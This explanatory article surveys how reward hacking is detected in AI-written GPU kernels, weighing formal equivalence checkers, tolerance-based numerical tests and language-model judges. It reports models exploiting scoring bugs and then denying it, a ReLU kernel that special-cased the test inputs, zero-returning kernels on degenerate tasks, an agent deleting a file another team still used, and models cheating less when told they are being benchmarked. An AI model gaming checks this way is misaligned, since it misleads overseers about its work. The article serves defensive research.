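# Combining formal checks, numerical tests and learned judges to detect reward exploitation

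## Reward exploitation and the problem of checking answers

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising a measured score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It can happen wherever a program grades an AI system's work, whether the score is used to train the system or to report its performance on a benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the training case as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

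A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work, and a gate is one or more checkers that the work must pass before it receives any reward. Developers can use three main kinds of checker. An exact semantic checker proves or refutes that two programs compute the same function on every allowed input. A numerical test runs both programs on sample inputs and accepts if their outputs differ by less than a set amount, called the tolerance. A judge is a language model that reads the work and returns a verdict. Combining the three kinds makes sense because they fail in different cases.

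### How a score becomes a target

The policy is the model being trained or tested. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a task and produces several attempts, the checker scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the update uses only the score, a shortcut that scores as well as an honest solution gets the same reinforcement, and if the shortcut is easier to find, it will replace the honest solution. A model can also exploit the checker without a training run, on a single attempt, by reasoning about how its work will be scored.

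Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the problem in symbols. Let *r\**(x, y) be the value that the developers really place on output y for task x, and let *r̃*(x, y) be the score that the checker gives. The "proxy gap" is

Δ(x, y) = *r\**(x, y) − *r̃*(x, y).

If both quantities are 1 for good work and 0 for bad, an exploit has *r̃* = 1 and *r\** = 0, so Δ = −1. The gap may be harmless while nobody optimises for the score, since ordinary attempts that score well are mostly good. Optimisation pushes the policy towards the unusual outputs where score and value differ. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

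Wang and colleagues trace the gap to compression, in which a checker maps many behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Automatic tests of code or mathematics are narrow, so they can have this problem too, although their objectivity has given them a reputation for being safe from it. A test that checks only final answers, for example, gives equal marks to every way of reaching them.

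The survey sorts exploits by what they act on. Feature-level exploits pad the output with surface traits that tend to score well, such as length or flattery. Representation-level exploits produce an acceptable-looking result without doing the work. Evaluator-level exploits take advantage of blind spots in a judge or learned scoring model, and environment-level exploits interfere with the tests, logs or tools used for scoring.

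### How common it is in late 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documented models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task's setup. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Instructions not to cheat did not help much. In METR's figures for one set of prompts, reproduced in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the exploitation rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

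The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the lowest rates mean little. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

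The low figures may also understate how often the newest models take shortcuts outside recognisable tests. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tentatively reports results from a quick experiment on one task built to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

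When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero lists two that found they generally do, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and a third that found the opposite. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers write that the industry lacks a general solution.

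Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.8%, a training run of a million attempts would contain 8,000 exploits, and each one that passed the gate would make further exploits more likely.

### Kernels that earn reward for speed

GPU kernel generation is the field where researchers have applied all three kinds of check to the same sort of program. A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor, and kernels account for most of a neural network's running time. The policy receives a reference, a trusted program written in PyTorch, which is a standard library for neural networks. The policy must then write a faster program that computes the same thing in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its processors.

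KernelBench, the best-known benchmark of this type, has 250 such problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole networks. Its test harness generates random inputs, runs the reference and the new kernel on them, compares the outputs and times both programs. In its simplest form the reward is

reward = *t*(reference) / *t*(kernel) if the outputs match, and 0 otherwise.

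The quickest way to speed up a computation is to leave some of it out, so the formula gives a kernel a higher reward for skipping any step whose omission the comparison doesn't detect.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of reward exploitation. One KernelBench problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so none are negative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of 374 times.

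Zhang and colleagues then re-scored seven frontier models after making two changes. They added hidden tests with inputs scaled up, scaled down or flipped in sign, and they let the reference use TF32, a faster arithmetic mode on recent NVIDIA processors that the original benchmark had left switched off. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. The hidden tests had the most effect on single operations, where they cut its speedup by 15% and the faster reference cut it by a further 23%. The hidden tests make the match in the formula stricter, while the TF32 change corrects *t*(reference). The second correction is needed because even a strict correctness checker can't detect when a correct kernel wins only because the reference ran with a feature disabled.

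### Why matching cannot mean equality

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation to the nearest number they can store. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Because of the rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) gives 0, because storable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and −10⁸ + 1 rounds back to −10⁸. A fast kernel splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial sums, so it almost never adds in the same order as the reference. TF32 increases the differences further because it rounds numbers to fewer digits before multiplying them. The outputs of two correct programs will therefore differ in their last digits, and a test that required identical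 outputs would reject correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues accept differences up to a tolerance of 10⁻³ for 32-bit outputs, but any such tolerance can also let a slightly wrong kernel pass.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the problem of checking answers decades before it arose in training language models. They call whatever decides whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) that researchers have put far more work into generating test inputs than into deciding whether the outputs are correct. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described the hardest case, "non-testable" programs, which people write to find answers they don't already have, so they have no known answer to compare the output against.

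Weyuker and Davis proposed a way around this called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program for the same job, written independently by a different team or in a different programming language. If the two programs agree on an input, the tester gains some confidence in both. A PyTorch reference serves as the pseudo-oracle for a kernel, which makes kernel generation one of the easier tasks to check.

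Comparing outputs with a reference implementation does not fully solve the problem. Agreement covers only the inputs tested, and the reference output is itself approximate because of rounding. Some references are useless as oracles. Zhang and colleagues dropped three KernelBench problems whose reference returns zero for every possible input, so a kernel that did no work would match it. The policy's code is also not independent of the reference. Agreement with a pseudo-oracle is persuasive because two separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the policy reads the reference before writing any code and gains from matching it by any means.

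An oracle also can't detect problems in behaviour it doesn't observe. Barr and colleagues count running time, power and memory as observable behaviour alongside a program's outputs, but most oracles check only a small part of this. The original KernelBench protocol ignored memory, and Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle gets its information. Their classes fit the modern checkers fairly well.

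| Class | Basis of the verdict | Publications | Nearest counterpart for kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of correct behaviour | 317 | Exact semantic checker |
| Derived | Another version of the program, its past runs, its documentation or its known properties | 245 | Numerical test against a reference |
| Implicit | General knowledge that some events, such as crashes, are faults | 76 | Checks for crashes and memory errors |
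| Human | A person's reading, where no automatic oracle exists | 56 | Judge |

The exact semantic checker does not quite fit its row, because few people write formal specifications for kernels. An equivalence proof therefore normally uses the reference program as its specification and inherits any mistake in it. Metamorphic relations link a program's outputs on related inputs, so they can be checked without knowing the correct output, and they belong with the derived oracles. The judge replaces the person in the last row and can use the same informal knowledge, including a sense of the task's purpose, which neither a proof nor a comparison of outputs contains.

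A judge may also give different verdicts on the same work. Barr and colleagues allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1. They note that repeated sampling can give the tester any desired level of confidence, provided that the oracle is right more than half the time on the case at hand. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't help when an exploit reliably misleads a judge, because the judge will keep giving the wrong answer.

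### The errors a checker can make

Suppose the task is to add three numbers and return the total, or zero if the total is negative. The reference adds from left to right. The checker runs each kernel on one input, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and passes it only if its output exactly matches the reference's, which is 0.6000000000000001 in 64-bit arithmetic.

One kernel adds from left to right but leaves out the rule about negative totals. Its output matches, so the checker passes it. This is a false accept, meaning that wrong or exploitative work gets through. Another kernel follows the rule but adds the last two numbers first, gets 0.6, and fails. This is a false reject, since the work is honest and correct. A third kernel needs a type of GPU that the test machine lacks, so it produces no output to compare. The checker should then return a refusal, which reports that it cannot decide, rather than a finding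 that the kernel is wrong.

Soundness and completeness describe the checker as a whole. Barr and colleagues define them against a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle *G* that is always right. A checker *D* is sound if *D*(a) ⇒ *G*(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G*(a) ⇒ *D*(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. The checker in the example is not sound, because it accepts the kernel without the negative rule, and not complete, because it rejects the reordered sum. A checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but in general no oracle can be both.

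In the false accept in this example, the faulty kernel's output for the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) was correct, so the checker was right to accept that run. In the formalism of Barr and colleagues, an oracle judges runs, but a reward is given for a program, which can be right on every tested run and wrong on the next. The ReLU kernel passed for the same reason, and testing a single negative input would have exposed it, though a more exact comparison would not. Fixing the false reject would instead take a small tolerance, so that the reordered sum passes. Extra inputs would not help there.

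A checker can refuse to give a verdict without losing soundness, because a refusal accepts nothing. Barr and colleagues allow for refusals by defining an oracle as a partial function, which may have no value for some cases. The developer still has to decide how much reward to give when the checker refuses. If a refusal gets no reward, the policy learns to avoid correct kernels that the checker cannot handle. If it gets the full reward, the policy has an incentive to write kernels that the checker cannot handle.

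## Exact semantic checkers

An exact semantic checker covers every allowed input by working with symbols in place of numbers. For an input *x*, the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged outputs *x*, while the reference outputs max(*x*, 0). These functions differ, for example at *x* = −1. Because the checker compares the formulas themselves, its result doesn't depend on which test inputs are chosen.

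The equivalence of arbitrary programs is undecidable, so no tool can settle every such comparison. A practical checker must restrict the kernels it covers or sometimes return no answer.

### Symbolic evaluation in Volta

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta compares two kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its processors. CUDA code compiles to PTX, so Volta can check kernels whether they come from people, compilers or language models.

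Volta first executes each kernel on symbolic inputs. A kernel's threads run in groups called thread blocks, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, an instruction at which threads wait for one another, and then moves to the next thread. It records which threads have read or written each memory cell since they last synchronised. If one thread writes a cell that another thread reads or writes with no barrier in between, Volta reports a data race, because the result could depend on which thread accessed the cell first. If all the threads are waiting and no barrier can release them, it reports a deadlock.

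A real GPU can interleave its threads in a vast number of orders, but Volta tries only one. Driscoll and colleagues justify this with a machine-checked confluence theorem: if one order finishes without a race or a deadlock, every other order ends in the same state.

The output of this first phase is a formula for each element of the result. Softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, makes a good example. With two inputs, a simple softmax kernel gives the first output as

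exp(*x*₀) / (exp(*x*₀) + exp(*x*₁)).

FlashAttention, a fast way to compute the attention layers of a language model, subtracts the larger input *M* = max(*x*₀, *x*₁) before taking exponentials, which keeps the numbers small:

exp(*x*₀ − *M*) / (exp(*x*₀ − *M*) + exp(*x*₁ − *M*)).

Cross-multiplying shows that the fractions are equal. Both products expand to exp(2*x*₀ − *M*) + exp(*x*₀ + *x*₁ − *M*), so the two kernels agree on this output for all values of *x*₀ and *x*₁.

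For the general case, Driscoll and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a sum of the form

*p*₁(*x*)·exp(*h*₁(*x*)) + … + *p*ₘ(*x*)·exp(*h*ₘ(*x*))

is zero for every *x*, where each *p* and *h* is a polynomial. Once terms with the same exponent have been merged, the sum is zero everywhere only if every *p* is zero. The argument rests on growth. As *x* becomes large, the term with the fastest-growing exponential outweighs all the others, so its coefficient must be zero, and the same reasoning then applies to the terms that remain. Volta can therefore subtract one kernel's formula from the other's and check that all the coefficients cancel.

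This special-purpose procedure is useful because a general solver can fail on exponentials. Z3, a widely used solver for logical formulas, handled all 18 of the team's benchmarks that contain no exponentials. On three FlashAttention kernels, however, it returned "unknown", even after more than five minutes with the rule eˣeʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ supplied as a hint.

Volta's guarantees hold for what Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs (CTA is NVIDIA's term for a thread block). In this class, tensor values cannot affect which branches a thread takes or which memory addresses it uses, and the tensor sizes and number of threads must be fixed in advance. Volta is complete for kernels in this class with formulas of the form above, meaning that if it finds two race-free kernels unequal, their outputs differ on some real input. Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention usually fit, because their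 loops depend only on tensor shapes. Sorting and top-k selection do not fit, because comparisons between values determine which elements move. A cumulative-product kernel that stops when its running product reaches zero does not fit either. Volta also does not support square roots, which many normalisation layers need. In such cases it raises an error, which a gate should count as a refusal.

Volta is fast on the kernels it covers. One test case was a convolution kernel that a language model had produced over 13 rounds of optimisation. The kernel ran at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed, and Volta proved it equivalent to a simple reference in about 46 seconds. A FlashAttention-2 kernel took 158 seconds.

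Volta also found faults that tests can miss. Three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on parallel sums contain races, because they rely on threads moving in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Work on the convolution kernel also revealed threads reading past the end of an array in shared memory. On the three GPU generations the team tried, such a read returns zeros without an error, and NVIDIA's memory checker may not report it.

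Volta's evaluation left a large gap because it compared only the first thread block of each kernel, which covers the whole output if every block behaves alike. Legitimate kernels usually meet that condition, but nothing requires a policy under optimisation pressure to write kernels that do. A kernel that did the work correctly only in the first block would pass. Volta could check every block, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that this may require too much computation for models with billions of parameters. A numerical test on the full output would catch the same shortcut with little computation.

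### Formulas for a solver

In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026) describe early work at the company Gimlet Labs on a checker for programs written in PyTorch or Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels. They chose to check programs at this higher level because a language model's mistakes first appear there.

Their pipeline has five phases. It extracts a graph of the PyTorch operations, expands Triton kernels into Triton's intermediate code, and breaks compound operations into simpler ones. It then rewrites operations on whole tensors as formulas about single numbers and passes the formulas to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. Developers usually prove two programs equivalent by having such a solver search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent.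 If it finds one, that input is a counterexample.

On KernelBench's single-operation problems, the checker proved 16 optimised kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a truncated 32-bit constant, which caused an error about 100 times smaller than a typical tolerance. An error that small may not matter in practice, but an exact checker still reports it because the two formulas differ, so the developer has to decide whether it matters.

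The method suits straight-line kernels without loops. Taneja and colleagues argue that language models often produce such kernels, but the restriction excludes most fast matrix multiplications, which use loops.

### Proofs from agents, checked by Lean

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) handles loops and more complicated kernels by having language-model agents write the proofs. The verdict depends only on Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically and rejects proofs with faulty reasoning.

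Their running example is a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. It copies a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the slabs, and reuses the same space for the next pair, 16 times in all. A barrier has to separate each multiplication from the next copy. Without it, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower thread is still reading. A kernel without the barrier can still pass every test, because the threads on a particular GPU may always finish reading in time, even though PTX does not guarantee this order. Extra test inputs would not help, because the fault depends on the timing of the threads, not the data.

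Under LARK's definition, a kernel *K* is equivalent to a PyTorch specification *S* if

∀*x* ∈ *D*, ∀σ: In(σ, *x*) ⇒ ⟦*K*⟧(σ)↓ ∧ Out(⟦*K*⟧(σ)) = ⟦*S*⟧(*x*).

Here *D* is the set of allowed inputs and σ is a starting state of the GPU, including its memory. In(σ, *x*) means that σ holds the input *x* in the agreed places. ⟦*K*⟧(σ) is the state after the kernel has run, and the arrow ↓ means that every possible execution finishes without a fault and in that state. Out reads the result from the agreed region of memory, and ⟦*S*⟧(*x*) is the output that the specification defines. The kernel must therefore finish safely and leave the correct output in the agreed region for every allowed input, whatever else the memory contains at the start.

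The condition must hold "whatever else the memory contains", which rules out exploits where a kernel copies an answer that an earlier run of the reference left in memory. Such a kernel would fail for starting states in which that memory holds something else.

To reason about ⟦*K*⟧, the team wrote a mathematical model of the GPU in Lean, with definitions for the operations of PTX, CUDA and HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). They compared each definition with real hardware on random operands. This exposed a mistake in the model, which defined an instruction that computes 2ˣ as eˣ. A fixed program translates each new kernel into the model without using an agent, and the proof then goes through three stages.

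The first stage is race freedom. Barriers divide a kernel's run into phases. Let *W*(*u*) and *R*(*u*) be the sets of memory cells that thread *u* writes and reads during a phase. For every phase, and every two different threads *u* and *v*, LARK must establish

*W*(*u*) ∩ *W*(*v*) = ∅ and *W*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

No thread may read or write a memory cell that another thread writes in the same phase. The same rule applies between larger groups of threads. If the rule holds, the order of the threads within a phase doesn't matter, so the model can run them one after another. The missing-barrier kernel fails this check, with a counterexample that identifies two threads and the memory cell where they conflict.

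In the next step, segmentation, an agent rewrites the model in a structured form *G*, in which repeated instructions become loops. This is needed because the model follows the kernel one instruction at a time, whereas the PyTorch reference operates on whole matrices, and a direct proof would have to work through the kernel operation by operation. In the matrix example, the code for the slabs becomes a single loop body that runs 16 times. The agent must then prove that *F*(σ) = *G*(σ) for every valid starting state σ, where *F* is the original model. This proof fails if the agent has segmented the kernel wrongly.

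In the equivalence stage, agents prove that *G* computes the same output as the PyTorch reference. They can now use induction, showing what one pass through a loop adds to the result and extending that to all the passes. Race freedom links the real kernel to *F*, segmentation links *F* to *G*, and equivalence links *G* to *S*. Together, these links establish the condition above. Because an agent could otherwise assume what it had to prove, a proof that Lean accepts counts only if it has no placeholders for missing steps and uses only Lean's standard axioms.

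Segmentation reduces token use on complicated kernels. Without it, the proof for a FlashAttention kernel took 29% more input tokens. For ReLU and plain matrix multiplication, the direct proof used fewer tokens.

### Certificates and their cost

The team tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel tasks with PyTorch references. Four models tried to verify the same kernels for twelve single operations.

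| Model | Proved on PTX (of 12) | Proved on CUDA (of 12) | Proved on HIP (of 12) | Input tokens per proof, including failed runs (PTX and CUDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 466 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2,170 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,617 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3,313 million |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna proved only functions that act on each element separately, such as ReLU. The strongest model, GLM 5.3, also used tokens most efficiently, because it used fewer on proofs it could not finish. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder tasks, which combine several operations and include FlashAttention, using an average of 107 million input and 1.7 million output tokens per task. GLM 5.3 proved one of the five.

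Zhang, Nie and colleagues conclude that automated verification keeps pace with kernel generation. Their results support this for a developer who wants to certify a finished kernel without employing a proof engineer, but the claim is much too strong for reinforcement learning. GLM 5.3's proofs cost $73 each, so certifying a million kernels would cost $73 million, and Lean's checks alone took 6 to 60 minutes per run. Volta takes a few minutes of processor time, which is easier to fit into training but still slow compared with a numerical test.

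To test whether a wrong kernel could get a certificate, the team made single changes to verified kernels for ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication, such as altering an operator, shifting an address or removing a barrier. LARK rejected all 42 mutants. Its static checks caught 11, and 10 failed on race freedom. Lean rejected the theorem for another 3 because the mutant needed an assumption that the task did not allow. For the remaining 18, the equivalence proof failed, and an agent, backed by an independent second opinion, concluded that the kernel computed a different function.

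The perfect score is the final count, taken after the team had corrected the theorem's premises and the way it extracts outputs, so the mutants partly served to debug the specification. Single edits to honest kernels also provide little evidence of what a policy would find if it searched for weaknesses over a long training run.

LARK also certified nine of ten production kernels from open-source libraries for running language models, such as vLLM and SGLang. The certificates apply to adapted versions of the kernels. All ten were rewritten slightly, and in nine of them at least one rewrite changed the meaning of the code. A common change was reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. One kernel lost the step that unpacks its 4-bit weights.

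### Rounding, timing and memory

Volta and LARK both treat numbers as exact reals, where the order of additions never matters, so neither needs a tolerance to pass a kernel that adds in a different order.

Exact semantic checkers cannot detect floating-point errors. For example, a kernel might compute the absolute value of *x* as the square root of *x*². This is correct over the reals, but in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest finite number is 65,504, an input of 300 squares to 90,000 and overflows to infinity. LARK's theorem does not cover rounding, overflow or quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits), so a numerical test has to check them separately. Volta treats conversion to a narrower number format as no change, so it passes a kernel that silently lowers its precision.

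LARK deliberately accepts some rounded constants. For example, it can treat a rounded value of log₂ e in a kernel as the exact number, and the report that accompanies the certificate lists the substitution. The Gimlet Labs checker, by contrast, counted a truncated constant as a bug. Two exact checkers can therefore give different results for the same line of code, depending on how they treat a decimal literal.

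The theorem doesn't cover speed either, so a certificate can't reveal a faulty timer or, as with TF32, an unfairly slow reference. On average, LARK's certified PTX kernels were 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch's optimising compiler and 1.46 times as fast as the best vendor library, and their proofs are equally valid whichever baseline a benchmark uses.

The theorem does not cover the scoring harness either. It assumes that the surrounding program launches the kernel as the task prescribes and reads the result from the right place. LARK also models the GPU as having unlimited memory and checks only the declared output region. A kernel could satisfy the equivalence condition and still write outside its own buffers, corrupting data that other code relies on. A developer who uses LARK as a gate would also need a memory checker and an isolated harness.

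### Correct kernels that get no certificate

The tenth production kernel was a softmax from llm.c, a small library for training language models. In its final pass, one thread reads an output cell that another thread writes, with no barrier between them. The kernel then discards the value it read, so the race is harmless and no output test can detect it. LARK rejected the kernel because its rule forbids any overlap between one thread's writes and another's reads, even if the value read is never used. A one-line rewrite removed the race without changing any output, and Opus 5.5 then proved the new version.

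This false reject took one line of code to resolve. Unsupported instructions are a more serious problem for a gate. LARK refuses kernels that use atomic operations, asynchronous memory transfers, the 16-bit bfloat16 format or 8-bit numbers, among other features, and some of the fastest code depends on them. NVIDIA's library routine for batched matrix multiplication uses asynchronous instructions that LARK doesn't support, and it ran 2.3 times as fast as the CUDA kernel in the test set. If refused kernels receive no reward, the policy will drift towards slower ones. LARK refused no correct kernel on these grounds in 116 runs on PTX and CUDA, but the production kernels among them had already been rewritten to suit the pipeline.

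LARK either certifies a kernel or rejects it, and a rejection does not establish whether the kernel is correct. The cause may be a real race, an unsupported instruction or an agent that reached its spending limit. None of the four models obtained a certificate for batched matrix multiplication or depthwise convolution on PTX or CUDA, but nothing in those runs suggested that the kernels were wrong. A gate should record the reason for each rejection and treat an exhausted budget as a refusal.

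### Trust boundaries

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is what the developer meant. Zhang, Nie and colleagues use the term "trust boundary" for everything a theorem depends on that Lean does not verify. They fix this boundary before they receive the kernel, so that neither the policy that wrote the kernel nor the agents that write the proof can influence it.

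LARK's trust boundary contains Lean, the model of the GPU, the definitions of its operations, the rules for where inputs and outputs sit in memory, and the task's declared arguments and launch settings. It also contains a standard theorem, taken from the literature, that race-free threads may run in any order. The code that reads a kernel into the model is mostly outside the boundary, because a second, much shorter program turns the parsed kernel back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. For PTX, this means people need to trust 320 lines of code instead of 1,405.

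The weakest item on the list is the Lean version of the PyTorch reference. Agents help write it and no proof covers it, so the team compares it with the original on random inputs. The exact checker therefore relies on a numerical test for its specification. This is still better than testing each kernel, because people can review the specification once and the policy does not write any of it.

An agent that writes both the theorem and its proof could choose a theorem that is easy to prove. In the extreme case, the theorem is vacuous, meaning that no situation satisfies its premise, so it holds for any kernel. Zhang, Nie and colleagues point to audits that found vacuous theorems in Lean benchmarks, and to models that altered a program when asked only to annotate it for a verifier. LARK guards against vacuity with a general proof that its premise can always be satisfied.

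Volta's specification is a second PTX kernel, so users have to trust a low-level program as the definition of correct behaviour. They also have to trust Volta's formula-comparison code, which no proof assistant has checked.

The statement also includes the set of allowed inputs *D*. If a developer copied the ReLU problem's test range of 0 to 1 into the specification, the kernel that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the equivalence condition, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

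### Requirements in ordinary language

A kernel task comes with a reference program that can serve as the specification, but most tasks for AI agents come with a request in words, so someone has to write the formal specification. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write it.

The model first breaks the request into small factual questions, each of which needs only part of the agent's record. Ordinary code extracts the answers where the record is structured, and the model reads the rest. The model then writes rules in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to combine the facts, and the Z3 solver decides whether the rules hold. Z3 doesn't use the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false one should have less effect.

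In one example from the paper, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The pipeline produces two rules:

- total cost ≤ budget, which holds because 750 ≤ 800
- flight booked ⇒ check-in date ≥ arrival date, which fails because 15 March is before 16 March.

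Z3's verdict of "unsafe" is correct, but the second rule is weaker than the request. The user wanted the hotel to start on the arrival day, but the formula also allows any later day. Z3 would correctly find that a booking from 17 March satisfies the formula, even though the traveller would have no room for a night. A policy trained against the rule could learn to exploit this gap.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the records of seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying judge. The ranges below give the lowest and highest accuracy across those seven.

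| Benchmark | What the judge must detect | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 52.5–72.2% | 58.6–72.0% | 71.8–84.1% |
| VitaBench | Broken user constraints | 59.3–74.4% | 62.1–76.2% | 64.2–82.1% |
| Deceivers | Fabricated results | 60.8–71.3% | 70.2–80.2% | 89.6–96.9% |

The reported improvement over language-model judges averages 16.6%. On the deception benchmark, a judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate when judging agents ten times its size.

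These figures measure agreement with other models. The correct label for each record was a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a mistake that all three share would count as correct. One of the three was also the judge under test.

Much of the gain probably comes from breaking a broad question into narrow ones rather than from formal proof. Once the facts are fixed, the final step in the Paris example is to compare two numbers and two dates, which ordinary code does just as reliably. Unlike Volta or LARK, the solver has no infinite set of inputs to cover. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's two tasks, turning the request into constraints and extracting facts from the record.

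### When the reference always returns zero

A reference program can be a bad specification too. For the three KernelBench problems that Zhang and colleagues dropped from *KernelBench-Verified*, simple algebra shows why the reference always returns zero:

- Problem 23 applies a convolution, then group normalisation, then an average. Group normalisation subtracts the mean of each group, so the average of what remains is zero.
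- Problem 80 reduces each row to its largest element and then subtracts the row's mean. A row with one element equals its own mean, so the result is zero, and the final activation function maps zero to zero.
- Problem 83 replaces every positive value with zero and then every negative value with zero.

GPT-5.5 noticed that all three references always output zero and returned zeros directly, for reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. An exact checker that supports the operations involved should certify these kernels, and stricter numerical tests would also pass them, because they match their references on every input. The fault lies in the tasks, which were meant to measure skill at writing fast convolutions and matrix multiplications but reward a model for noticing that it can skip them.

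To look for other cases, the team ran all 250 references with three random seeds under each of four input distributions, and flagged any reference whose output never changed. The standard distribution on its own produced many false alarms, mostly from deep untrained networks whose outputs were too small to tell apart from rounding noise. Only the three problems above had constant outputs under all four distributions.

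Three other problems allow speedups of more than 10 times through legitimate algebra, such as merging two averages where one is redundant. The team kept them because their outputs still depend on the input. An equivalence proof would give the same result for a kernel that exploits either kind of problem, so a person had to decide which group to keep based on what the benchmark was for.

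## Numerical tests with a tolerance

A numerical test runs the kernel on a real GPU, so its result reflects the rounding, overflow and lowered precision that Volta and LARK leave out. But it covers only the chosen inputs, and it accepts any output within the tolerance of the reference.

### The acceptance rule

Most kernel benchmarks compare outputs with PyTorch's allclose function. If *x* is one element of the kernel's output and *y* is the same element of the reference's output, the kernel passes when

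|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*y*|

for every element. The left side is the error. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance, and the relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance in proportion to the reference value. With both set to 10⁻³, a reference value of 50 may be off by 0.051, nearly all of it from rtol. A reference value of 0.002 may be off by about 0.001, nearly all of it from atol, so any output from 0.001 to 0.003 passes. The rule needs atol because a relative allowance shrinks to nothing when the correct answer is zero.

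KernelBench uses the same value for its absolute and relative tolerances. Shah and Shrestha (2026) report in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that this value was originally 10⁻², with five random inputs tested at one shape. The current code uses 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit outputs and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones.

### How much error a correct kernel makes

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, each addition can introduce a relative error of up to *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6×10⁻⁸. If the errors in a sum of *N* numbers all had the same sign, the total relative error could reach about *Nu*, which is 6% for a million terms. In practice, some additions round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and the total error grows with √*N*.

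Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, builds on a 2019 theorem by Higham and Mary that makes this precise. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, then with high probability the error in a sum of terms *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ is at most about

λ·√*N*·*u*·(|*t*₁| + … + |*t*ₙ|),

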